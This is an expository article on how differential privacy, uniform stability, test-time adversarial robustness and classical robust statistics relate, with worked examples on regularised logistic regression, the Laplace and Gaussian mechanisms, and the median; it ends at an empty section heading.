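# How adversarial robustness and differential privacy relate to classical robustness and algorithmic stability

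## What each guarantee requires to stay nearly the same

Robust statistics, algorithmic stability, differential privacy (DP) and adversarial robustness all require that a small change in a procedure's input have only a small effect on its output. In robust statistics, a few wrong entries in the data should not ruin an estimate, such as an average income. Algorithmic stability requires that a learning algorithm's predictions hardly depend on any single training example. Under DP, the probability of each possible published result should be nearly the same whatever one person's record contains. Adversarial robustness, in its most common sense, requires that a trained model's prediction for an image or a message not flip when someone alters that input slightly.

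Theorems connect these notions, but one guarantee does not generally imply another. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model with differential privacy, the guarantee concerns the patients whose records were used in training. The model may still give different diagnoses for two nearly identical scans of a new patient.

### Origins, and two meanings of "adversarial robustness"

Robust statistics is the oldest of these fields. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) credits Tukey as apparently the first to recognise, in a 1960 paper, how sensitive some standard procedures are to barely noticeable departures from their assumptions. Tukey's paper implied that robustness was a matter of continuity, and Huber and Hampel worked out the mathematics during the 1960s. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) also introduced the breakdown point, the smallest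 share of corrupted records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far.

Work on stability began with a different aim, to predict how well a trained model will do on new data. In the late 1970s Rogers, Wagner and Devroye derived error bounds for nearest-neighbour and similar rules from the effect of deleting one training example. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) extended the approach to a large class of learning algorithms, including support vector machines. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced DP, under the name ε-indistinguishability, for databases that answer statistical queries. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues for the discovery of adversarial examples, which are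 test inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model errs.

Papers use "adversarial robustness" to mean three different things. Pinot and colleagues mean robustness to altered test inputs. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, call an algorithm adversarially robust when it tolerates an adversary who corrupts the training data. With a spam filter, the first adversary misspells a few words in a message to get it through, while the second adds mislabelled messages to the filter's training data. "Test-time robustness" is an unambiguous name for resistance to the first adversary, and "data poisoning" is one for the second adversary's attack. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) uses the term for algorithms that summarise a stream of data while an adversary chooses queries based on earlier answers.

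### Four questions and four definitions

We can compare such guarantees by asking what may change, how the size of the change and the closeness of the outputs are measured, and whether the requirement covers every input or only typical ones.

For DP, let S and S′ be neighbouring datasets, that is, datasets of the same size that differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε,δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

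Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, since the data are fixed and can be arbitrary. Pure DP means δ = 0. With ε = 0.1, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105. Some authors instead call two datasets neighbours when one is the other plus one record. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a pure guarantee of ε under their definition implies a guarantee of 2ε under this one.

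Pure DP bounds the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, whereas cryptographers usually settle for a weaker measure, the largest difference between those probabilities. Dwork and colleagues show with an example why bounding the difference does not ensure privacy. Suppose that a mechanism picks one of n records at random and publishes it. Replacing a record changes the probability of any event by at most 1/n, but every run exposes somebody. Pure DP rules the mechanism out because a record found in only one of the two datasets is published with probability 1/n under that dataset and zero under the other, which makes the ratio infinite. The mechanism does satisfy DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ must be far below 1/n to give meaningful protection.

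Uniform stability looks at the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. Write ℓ(A(S), z) for the loss on example z of the model that A learns from S. The algorithm has uniform stability β if, for all neighbouring S and S′ and every z,

|E ℓ(A(S), z) − E ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β,

where E averages over any randomness in the training. Bousquet and Elisseeff state the condition for deterministic algorithms and for the removal of an example. Their β becomes at most 2β for a replacement, and they reserve the word "stable" for algorithms whose β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also define weaker versions, such as hypothesis stability, which averages the change in loss over random training sets and test examples.

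In test-time robustness the training data play no part. A classifier h is robust at the input x, up to size r, if

h(x + v) = h(x) for every v with ‖v‖_p ≤ r.

The p-norm ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |v_i|^p over all coordinates, and for p = ∞ it is the largest single |v_i|. The size of a change can depend heavily on p. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 greyscale image with values between 0 and 1 changes by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in the ∞-norm, 2.8 in the 2-norm and 78.4 in the 1-norm. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 in the ∞-norm can therefore change every pixel slightly but cannot turn even one from black to white. Pinot and colleagues extend the condition from one input to the whole classifier by requiring it to hold for all but a share γ of the inputs that the data distribution produces.

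The last definition concerns an estimator A of some quantity μ, such as a mean, from a sample S of n independent draws. Following Asi and colleagues, A is robust to a contamination fraction η (they write τ) with error α if, with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw of S,

‖A(S′) − μ‖ ≤ α for every S′ that differs from S in at most ηn records.

Because the bound covers every such S′, it holds against an adversary who sees the sample before choosing what to replace. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaker adversaries. The first must pick the records at random and fix the distribution of the replacements in advance. The second is weaker still and can only swap random records for fresh draws from the original distribution. For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, fresh draws move the plain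 average by about √(η/n). The adversary who sees the sample can move any estimator with the best possible accuracy on clean data by at least the order of η. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, these are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

This definition also differs from the others in that it compares the output with the truth rather than with the output on unaltered input. Iverson and colleagues also study the distance between A(S′) and A(S), which they call empirical sensitivity. If an estimator is within α of the truth on both samples, its output moves by at most 2α. But α includes ordinary sampling error, so 2α can greatly overstate how far a single bad record moves the output.

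| Guarantee | What may change | Size of the change | Closeness of outputs | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε,δ)-DP | One training record | Number of records that differ | Probability of any set of outputs, up to a factor e^ε plus δ | Every dataset |
| Uniform stability | One training record | Number of records that differ | Loss on any example, up to β | Every dataset |
| Test-time robustness | The test input | p-norm, up to r | Same predicted label | One given input, or all but a share γ |
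| Robust estimation | Up to ηn records of the sample | Share of records that differ | Distance from the true value, up to α | All but a share γ of samples |

### How far one guarantee carries over to another

DP and uniform stability differ only in how they measure closeness, and here an implication holds. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states it as a lemma: if the loss lies between 0 and M, an (ε,δ)-DP algorithm has uniform stability (e^ε − 1 + δ)M. The expected loss equals the integral, over t from 0 to M, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. For a fixed example, the models whose loss exceeds t form a set of outputs, so DP applies to each of these probabilities. Integration gives

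E ℓ(A(S), z) ≤ e^ε · E ℓ(A(S′), z) + δM,

and since the expected loss on the right is at most M, the two sides' losses differ by at most the stated amount.

For ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, the lemma gives β = 0.105M. At ε = 1 it gives 1.72M, which is vacuous because the loss cannot change by more than M. For pure DP, rearranging the inequality gives (1 − e^−ε)M, or 0.63M at ε = 1, which is still far above the 1/n that Bousquet and Elisseeff look for. Reaching 1/n this way requires an ε of about 1/n, and Dwork and colleagues point out that outputs with ε much below 1/n cannot usefully approximate any statistic of the data. Requiring privacy is therefore an inefficient way to get stability. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, prove much sharper stability bounds directly for algorithms that average their output over many perturbed copies of the data.

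Stability does not imply DP. A deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the data cannot satisfy DP with δ below 1. If two datasets give different outputs, changing one into the other record by record must change the output at some step, where the probability of the previous output drops from 1 to 0. Many deterministic algorithms are nonetheless stable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that two models can have very different parameters but almost identical predictions, in which case the loss barely changes even though the parameters reveal which dataset produced them.

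The comparison between DP and robust estimation is less one-sided. Asi and colleagues note that DP is stricter in two respects, since it covers every dataset and requires whole distributions to be close. But it typically protects against changes in only about 1/ε records, while a robust estimator can often withstand changes in a constant fraction η of them. In a sample of 10,000, ε = 0.1 corresponds to about 10 records and η = 0.05 to 500.

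A guarantee for typical inputs can average over the data or over the change made to them. Iverson and colleagues draw the dataset at random and let the adversary choose the worst corruption. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) define average-case stability for an arbitrary dataset in which the record that changes is chosen at random. They compare this with worst-case stability, which limits the effect of changing even the most influential record. The two requirements allow about the same accuracy when estimating the mean of bounded data, but the worst-case requirement reduces accuracy considerably more when the data have heavy tails, because a rare record can then be enormous.

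### Lipschitz continuity

Most of these definitions descend from one idea in analysis. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

for all x and x′, so that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. Each field fills in its own two distances. For datasets the input distance is usually the Hamming distance, the number of records in which they differ. If the output distance is the largest gap in loss on any example, L is the uniform stability β. For pure DP the output is a probability distribution, and the distance between two distributions is the largest absolute logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the same event. *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries* (2021) accordingly describes an ε-DP mechanism as simply an ε-Lipschitz function from databases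 to distributions. *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) carries the condition over to data that form a vector and can change by any small amount, by requiring that the log-probabilities be ε-Lipschitz.

A classifier's scores can be Lipschitz in the input, although its label cannot be in any useful sense because it must jump somewhere. Suppose a model predicts the label with the highest score, each score is L-Lipschitz, and the top score leads the next by m. An alteration of size r moves each score by at most Lr and shrinks the lead by at most 2Lr, so the label stays the same if r < m/(2L). With a lead of 0.6 and L = 2, no alteration smaller than 0.15 can change the prediction, so 0.15 is a certified radius.

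Pinot and colleagues write test-time robustness and DP in the same form. They let the classifier return a distribution over labels and measure the closeness of two such distributions by the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the log-ratio of pure DP as a limiting case. If no exceptional inputs are allowed (γ = 0), the two definitions become the same inequality, though x stands for a database in DP and an image in robustness.

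Robust statistics has the loosest tie to the Lipschitz condition. Hampel used continuity, which doesn't limit how fast the output changes, and measured the distance between distributions with the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are close in this distance if you can turn one into the other by moving a small share of the probability anywhere and the rest only slightly. This covers both gross errors in a few records and rounding errors in all of them. The mean is not continuous in this sense. For example, moving one thousandth of the probability from near zero to one million shifts the mean by about 1,000.

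### The basic tools of differential privacy

To make a numerical result private, one adds noise in proportion to how much a single record could change it. The global sensitivity Δ of a function is the largest change in its value between any two neighbouring datasets, which makes it the function's Lipschitz constant in the Hamming distance. Local sensitivity is the largest change from replacing one record in the dataset at hand, and it can be much smaller. The number of people in a survey who answered yes has Δ = 1. An average of n incomes has no finite Δ unless one first clips the incomes to a range; with a range of 0 to 200,000 and n = 1,000, Δ is 200.

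The Laplace mechanism of Dwork and colleagues publishes f(S) plus a random number Y from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|y|/b), with b = Δ/ε. Suppose that 230 of 1,000 respondents said yes and that ε = 0.5, so b = 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 and stays within 6 of zero in 95 per cent of runs. If the survey is a random sample from a large population, chance in the sampling alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 13, so the noise costs little accuracy. To see why the result is private, compare the density of an output o under two neighbouring datasets:

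exp(−|o − f(S)|/b) / exp(−|o − f(S′)|/b) ≤ exp(|f(S) − f(S′)|/b) ≤ exp(Δ/b) = e^ε.

For example, the output 233 is 3 away from the true count of 230 and 4 away from 229, the count a neighbouring dataset might have. This output is e^(1/2), or about 1.65, times as likely when the count is 230 as when it is 229, which is exactly the maximum ratio allowed.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and gives (ε,δ)-DP. For ε below 1, a standard deviation just above Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough. For the single count, with δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 10.6, which is larger than the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. Gaussian noise can be the smaller of the two when many numbers are released at once, because it depends on sensitivity in the 2-norm, while Laplace noise depends on sensitivity in the 1-norm. If one person can change each of 100 counts by 1, these sensitivities are 10 and 100.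 At ε = 0.5 for the whole list, the standard deviation for each count is 106 with Gaussian noise and 283 with Laplace noise.

A DP guarantee survives post-processing, which is any computation on the output that does not use the data again. An analyst may round the noisy count, replace a negative value with zero or feed it into another model. The guarantee holds because the event that the processed result lands in some set is also an event about the original output, which the DP inequality already covers. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives this as a reason to define stability through distributions. Under other notions, an analysis can be unstable even if each step is stable, because the analyst chooses later steps in response to earlier results.

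Under composition, when several results are released from the same data, the probability ratios multiply and the values of ε add up, so k releases that each satisfy pure ε-DP together satisfy kε-DP. Smith reports that the total grows only roughly as ε√k if one accepts a small δ, even when each analysis depends on the results of the previous ones. The full formula is ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1). For ten thousand releases at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 100, which is a worthless guarantee, while the formula with δ = 10⁻⁶ gives 6.3.

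Group privacy covers several records in one release. If S and S′ differ in k records, a chain of k neighbouring steps leads from one to the other. Each step changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so pure DP holds for the group with kε. This growth is linear in k, whereas under composition ε can grow roughly as √k. A household of four in the survey above has ε = 2, which allows a factor of 7.4. For twenty people the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and the guarantee gives almost no protection. When δ is positive it grows too, to k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

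## A regularised linear classifier with all three guarantees computed

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is about the simplest model for which one can work out stability, privacy and test-time robustness by hand. Suppose a hospital has records of n past patients, each with a vector x_i of d features and a label y_i, which is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. The hospital has scaled the features so that no x_i is longer than 1. The classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x, and training picks the weights w that minimise

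J(w) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The margin, y_i w·x_i, is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^−margin) falls as the margin grows. The last term is the penalty, or regulariser, which keeps ‖w‖, the 2-norm of the weights, small. In the example below, n = 10,000, d = 50, λ = 0.01 and ‖w‖ = 5 after training.

### How far one record can move the weights

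The penalty makes J strongly convex, which means that its gradient ∇J changes at a rate of at least λ in every direction. For any two weight vectors w and w′,

(∇J(w) − ∇J(w′))·(w − w′) ≥ λ‖w − w′‖².

Let w minimise J on the dataset S, and let w′ minimise the corresponding function J′ on a neighbouring dataset S′. The two functions differ only in the loss on one record, divided by n. The gradient of that loss is never longer than ‖x_i‖, hence never longer than 1, so the gradients of J and J′ differ by a vector of length at most 2/n. At w the gradient of J is zero. At w′ the gradient of J′ is zero, which leaves J with a gradient of length at most 2/n there. The left side of the inequality is therefore at most (2/n)‖w − w′‖, and dividing by λ‖w − w′‖ gives

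‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2/(nλ).

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove this bound for any differentiable convex loss whose slope is at most 1. In the example it equals 0.02, regardless of the number of features. The score of a test input of length at most 1 therefore changes by at most 0.02. The loss changes by no more than the score, so the algorithm has uniform stability β = 0.02. Bousquet and Elisseeff's general theorem for regularised learning gives 0.01 for removing a record, and so the same 0.02 for replacing one. The theorem also covers support vector machines and regularised least squares.

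### From stability to the generalisation gap

Stability limits the average generalisation gap. A training record z_i and a new record z are random draws from the same population, so swapping them changes no average. A model trained with z_i therefore has the same average loss on z_i as a model trained with z in its place has on z. The loss on new data is the loss on z of the model trained with z_i. These two models come from neighbouring datasets, so their losses on z differ by at most β, and the expected gap is at most 0.02.

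An average over datasets is little comfort to someone who has only one, or who trains many versions and keeps the one with the lowest training loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff's main theorem gives a bound that holds with high probability. If β₀ is the stability under removal and the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − p the gap is at most

2β₀ + (4nβ₀ + M)·√(ln(1/p)/(2n)).

Replacing one record changes the gap by at most 4β₀ + M/n. The proof uses this bound in McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent records strays from its mean when no single record has much influence.

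The gradient of J is zero at the minimum, and taking its inner product with w shows that λ‖w‖² equals the average of m/(1 + e^m) over the training margins m. That expression never exceeds 0.279, so with λ = 0.01, ‖w‖ is at most 5.3 for any dataset. No loss exceeds 5.3 either, so we can take M = 5.3 in the theorem. For p = 0.01 the theorem then bounds the gap by 6.2, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

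If λ shrank as 1/√n, more data would not help, because β₀ would be 1/√n and the main term of the bound would stay at about 6.1 for every n. The example's λ is exactly 1/√10,000. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) explain in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that the 1/√n rate gives the best expected loss in a broad class of convex problems, because a heavier penalty pulls the weights too far towards zero.

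Feldman and Vondrak's *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) had already given a bound that does shrink. They prove this by considering runs of the algorithm on many independent datasets and using a differentially private rule to select a run whose gap is close to the largest. Because the selection is itself stable, even the selected run has a small expected gap, so large gaps must be rare. Privacy is used only in the proof, and the algorithm they analyse need not be private.

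The 2019 proof instead compares the gap on n records with the gap on a subset of n′ records. Applying the old bound to the subset gives roughly β√n′ + 1/√n′, which reaches its minimum of 2√β at n′ = 1/β. This recovers the 2018 rate. Applying the argument recursively improves on that rate and gives nearly optimal high-probability guarantees for regularised convex learning and stochastic gradient descent. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortens the proof and removes a logarithmic factor. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that any further improvement is limited to logarithmic factors.

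For losses between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and the dependence on p, the results compare as follows.

| Result | Size of the gap | If β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β√n + 1/√n | Does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √β + 1/√n | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β(log n)² + 1/√n | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | β log n + 1/√n | (log n)/√n |
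| Lower bound, 2020 | β + 1/√n | 1/√n |

Feldman and Vondrak bound the average squared gap by 16β² + 2/n for losses between 0 and 1, and this is the most useful result at n = 10,000, where the constants and logarithms still matter. Rescaled to M = 5.3, it gives a root-mean-square gap of at most 0.11, and a gap below 0.35 in at least 90 per cent of samples. For comparison, setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of 0.69 on every patient.

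A classifier with a small gap can still be inaccurate. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that an algorithm which always returns the same answer is perfectly stable but statistically meaningless. Raising λ moves logistic regression toward such an algorithm.

### Stable weights can still reveal a record

Although no patient can move the weights by more than 0.02, publishing them exactly can expose a patient almost completely. Setting the gradient of J to zero gives

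nλw = Σ y_i x_i / (1 + exp(y_i w·x_i)).

An attacker who knows w, λ and every record but the last can subtract the known terms to obtain the last patient's term. This term points in the direction of y_n x_n, and solving one equation for the missing length leaves at most two candidates for y_n x_n. Greater stability makes the term a smaller share of the total, but the attacker can still recover it because they have the exact sum.

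Logistic regression is thus stable but not private, which *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) notes is possible for deterministic algorithms.

Random noise closes the gap between the two requirements. In the method that Chaudhuri and colleagues call output perturbation, the hospital computes w and publishes w + b, where b is a random vector with density proportional to

exp(−(nλε/2)·‖b‖).

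S and S′ can lead to the same published vector only if their noise vectors differ by w − w′, whose length is at most 2/(nλ). The ratio of the two densities is therefore at most exp((nλε/2)·2/(nλ)) = e^ε, which proves pure DP. The Laplace mechanism uses the same argument, with the absolute value of a number instead of the length of a vector.

The expected length of b is 2d/(nλε), or 1.0 in the example with ε = 1. This is a fifth of the length of w, but the effect on predictions is proportionally smaller because a random vector in 50 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given input. For a patient whose x has length 1, the noise shifts the score by a standard deviation of 0.14, so a score of 0.5 changes sign in fewer than one run in 1,000. With 5,000 features, the noise would have length 100 and would shift scores by about 1.4, enough to reverse many predictions. The noise added for privacy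 therefore disturbs predictions more as the dimension grows, even though the stability bound stays the same.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also propose objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term b·w/n to J before minimising it. In the example, b has an expected length of about 100, and strong convexity again limits the average shift in the weights to about 1.0. The actual shift is smaller in directions where the training loss curves, because its curvature adds to the penalty's. In their experiments on demographic and benchmark data, objective perturbation was generally more accurate than output perturbation.

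Both methods give less protection than the formula gives if the hospital ignores the solver's error or how λ was chosen. The bound of 0.02 applies to the exact minimiser. If the solver stops within a distance τ of it, the bound becomes 0.02 + 2τ and output perturbation needs more noise. Choosing λ by trying several values on the same patients uses their data again. Chaudhuri and colleagues handle this by training a classifier for each value on a separate part of the data and picking one with a randomised private rule, which requires considerably more data.

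### Private training is always stable

By the lemma given earlier, DP implies uniform stability of at most e^ε − 1 + δ for losses between 0 and 1. A sharper bound holds for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Fix an example z, and let p be the probability that A(S) misclassifies it and q the probability that A(S′) does. DP applies both to the set of models that misclassify z and to the set that classify it correctly, which gives

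p ≤ e^ε·q + δ and 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ.

Adding the two inequalities and solving for p − q,

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Exchanging S and S′ gives the same limit on q − p. For ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.46, compared with 0.63 from the earlier bound for pure DP.

Under the 0–1 loss, privacy brings a kind of stability that the original classifier lacks. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that a deterministic classifier can only have uniform stability 0 or 1 under this loss, since each prediction either stays the same or flips. If an input's score is almost exactly zero, its predicted label may flip when the weights move by 0.02. With output perturbation, such an input gets each label with probability close to one half, whichever neighbouring dataset the hospital used.

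For output perturbation, a direct calculation gives much tighter bounds than these general ones. If we add the same noise vector b to w and w′, they stay within 0.02 of each other, so the expected logistic loss changes by at most 0.02, as it did without noise. For the 0–1 loss, the change depends on how much the noise density changes when its centre moves by 0.02. Only the component of this movement along the noise vector changes the density, and in 50 dimensions that component averages about 11 per cent of the movement. The misclassification probability of any example therefore changes by at most 0.057. The general bound is 0.46, which is weaker because it must hold for every ε-DP algorithm.

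### An altered test input

Now fix the weights and let an adversary add to a patient's x any vector v of length at most r. The margin changes by y w·v, which is at least −r‖w‖ and reaches that value when v points directly against y w. Since the loss falls as the margin grows,

max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of ln(1 + exp(−y w·(x + v))) = ln(1 + exp(−(y w·x − r‖w‖))).

The worst loss is therefore the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by r‖w‖. Adversarial training of a neural network has to search for an approximate worst case, whereas here the formula gives it exactly. Consider an ill patient with a score of 0.5. The loss is 0.47 on the unaltered input and at most 0.58 for r = 0.05. At r = 0.1 the margin reaches zero, so the certified radius is

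|w·x|/‖w‖ = 0.5/5 = 0.1.

This is the distance from x to the plane where the score is zero, so no shorter change to x can alter the label, but a slightly longer one can.

The same calculation works for other norms with a different measure of w. If the adversary may change every feature by up to r, the margin can fall by as much as r times the 1-norm of w. With 50 weights of equal size and a 2-norm of 5, the 1-norm is about 35, and the patient's radius is only 0.014 per feature.

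A classifier with noise added for privacy can still be certified. Anyone can apply the formula to the published weights, and because this is post-processing, it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The noise increases the length of the weight vector to about 5.1. In about 95 per cent of runs, our patient's score stays between 0.22 and 0.78, so the certified radius is between 0.04 and 0.15. The hospital can therefore publish a single classifier that is stable, satisfies DP with ε = 1 and has a certified radius for each test input.

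The penalty affects this radius less directly than it affects stability or privacy. Doubling λ halves both the bound on the weight change and the noise. It also shortens w, but if all the weights shrink in proportion, the score shrinks with them and the radius stays the same. The penalty can therefore increase the radius only by changing the direction of w.

### The penalty as a defence against altered training data

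Robust optimisation offers a different reason to penalise large weights. It chooses the solution that does best under the worst change to the data within a stated set. Least-squares regression, which seeks weights w such that the data matrix X gives Xw close to the targets y, shows the idea. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) cites the identity

max over ‖D‖ ≤ c of ‖(X + D)w − y‖ = ‖Xw − y‖ + c‖w‖,

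where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of D. The left side cannot exceed the right, because Dw is never longer than c‖w‖, and the adversary reaches equality by pointing Dw in the direction of the existing error. Minimising the worst case is therefore the same as adding a penalty. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes similar results for the lasso, a regression method that penalises the 1-norm and sets many weights to exactly zero.

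Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove an equivalence for classification. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Suppose that an adversary may move all the training inputs, but the lengths of the movements must add up to at most c. If no plane separates the two labels, then for every w (and any constant added to the score)

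worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss + c‖w‖.

The proof uses the fact that when the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one record. Moving that record can raise its hinge loss by ‖w‖ per unit of distance. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that record can therefore add c‖w‖, and no other division of the budget adds more.

Their penalty is c‖w‖, while the classifier above uses (λ/2)‖w‖². Comparing gradients shows that the two give the same solution when c = nλ‖w‖. A support vector machine with the n, λ and ‖w‖ of the example would thus be optimal against a total budget of 500, or 0.05 per record on average. For the logistic loss, c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the adversary's gain, because the slope of the loss is always below 1.

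Xu and colleagues' result depends on the adversary having one budget shared across all n records. If the adversary could move each record by c, the penalty might have to be as large as nc‖w‖, which they consider overly conservative. A test-time adversary has a separate budget for each input. Training against that adversary means minimising the average loss with every margin reduced by r‖w‖. This differs from adding a fixed penalty because the extra loss is close to zero for records with large margins and close to r‖w‖ for badly misclassified ones. Xu and colleagues' result also concerns the total loss on the training data, so it does not certify any individual prediction.

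Robustness in this sense can nonetheless explain why a classifier works on new data. Xu and colleagues treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. As the data grow, almost every test example has a training example with the same label close by, so a classifier whose training loss stays low when the inputs move slightly also does well on the test set. The argument does not use stability, and the lasso shows that an algorithm can be robust without being stable. The lasso solves a robust optimisation problem, but Chakraborty and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm constrained to give sparse solutions can be stable in the worst case. Stability concerns the replacement of a whole record, which is a larger change than a small movement of the inputs and may affect which weights are zero.

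### Two counterexamples

In logistic regression, the same penalty helps to control all three properties. Privacy and test-time robustness are nevertheless independent of each other, as two extreme classifiers show.

A learning algorithm can ignore its training data and always return a classifier that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,000 equal strips and predicts +1 and −1 in alternate strips. Replacing a training record does not change the classifier, so the algorithm satisfies DP with ε = δ = 0 and has uniform stability 0. But every input lies within 0.0005 of a strip with the opposite label, or within 0.001 if it is in one of the two end strips. Thinner strips make these distances as small as one likes. The example is artificial, but a hospital that adopts a model trained entirely on public images is in a similar position, because the model is perfectly private with respect to the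 hospital's patients and may still be easy to fool.

The opposite case is an algorithm that predicts the first training record's label for every input. Changing a test input never changes the prediction, so the certified radius is infinite. Replacing the first record with one that has the other label reverses every prediction, so the uniform stability under the 0–1 loss is 1, the worst possible value. DP also fails for every δ below 1, because this replacement can change the probability of predicting +1 from 1 to 0.

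This classifier also shows that uniform stability is not necessary for a small generalisation gap. Its error rates on training data and new data differ only because it always classifies the first training record correctly. If both labels are equally common, the expected gap is 1/(2n), or 0.00005 for 10,000 records.

Randomisation makes the second classifier private without affecting its robustness. The classifier now predicts the first record's label for every input with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 for ε = 1, and otherwise predicts the opposite label for every input. Replacing one record then changes the probability of either output by a factor of at most e^ε. Replacing the first record can change the chance of misclassifying an example from 0.27 to 0.73. This difference of 0.46 equals the limit derived above, so no tighter bound can hold for all ε-DP algorithms.

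## The median: from classical robust statistics to privacy

In logistic regression, the penalty limits how much any one record can influence the fitted model, whatever the dataset. The median is the standard example of a robust statistic, but a single record can still change it a lot in atypical datasets. Differential privacy must hold for every dataset, and several early methods for private statistics are ways of handling these exceptions.

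### Influence, breakdown and qualitative robustness

Suppose five people earn 20, 24, 27, 31 and 38 thousand a year. Their mean income is 28 and the median, the middle value, is 27. If someone types 3,800 instead of 38, the mean jumps to about 780 and the median stays at 27.

The influence function describes such effects for a whole population. Let T(F) be the value of a statistic for the distribution F, and mix into F a small share t of records that all equal x. Then

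IF(x) = lim as t → 0 of [T((1 − t)F + tδ_x) − T(F)] / t,

where δ_x puts all its probability on x. The mean of the mixture is (1 − t)μ + tx, so the mean has influence function x − μ, which grows without limit. For the median M of a distribution with density f, suppose that x lies above M. The new median must have a share 1/(2(1 − t)) of the original distribution below it, or about 1/2 + t/2, so it lies about t/(2f(M)) higher than M. The influence is therefore 1/(2f(M)) for every x above the median and −1/(2f(M)) for every x below it, however far away x is.

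Statisticians call the largest absolute influence the gross-error sensitivity. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it is infinite for the mean and 1.25 for the median. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2008) also uses a finite-sample version, which adds a record x to n existing ones and multiplies the resulting change by n + 1. For the five incomes, this gives x − 28 for the mean. The median of six incomes is the midpoint of the middle two, so the result for the median is 12 for every x above 31 and −9 for every x below 24.

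The influence function describes the effect of very small amounts of contamination, whereas the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of records whose replacement can move an estimate arbitrarily far. In a sample of five, replacing one record can do this to the mean, but it takes three for the median. Let n = 2m − 1 and write x_(1), …, x_(n) for the records in increasing order, so that the median is x_(m). Iverson and colleagues show that after k < m replacements the median still lies between x_(m−k) and x_(m+k). At least m + k of the original records were no larger than x_(m+k), and at least m of them remain, so the new median cannot exceed that value. A symmetric argument gives the lower bound. The breakdown point of the median is thus m/n, which approaches one half in large samples, while that of the mean is 1/n.

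Hampel's qualitative robustness is a continuity condition on the distribution of the estimate. An estimator is qualitatively robust at F if for every a > 0 there is a b > 0 such that, for every sample size and every distribution G within Prokhorov distance b of F, the distribution of the estimate under G is within distance a of its distribution under F. The mean fails this condition at every F. The median satisfies it wherever the population has a single median, but not if half the population is at 0 and half at 1, because a tiny shift in the proportions then determines whether the median of a large sample is 0 or 1. Like DP, the condition compares two output distributions, but its randomness comes from sampling the data, whereas the randomness in DP comes only from the algorithm.

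### A robust statistic with the largest possible sensitivity

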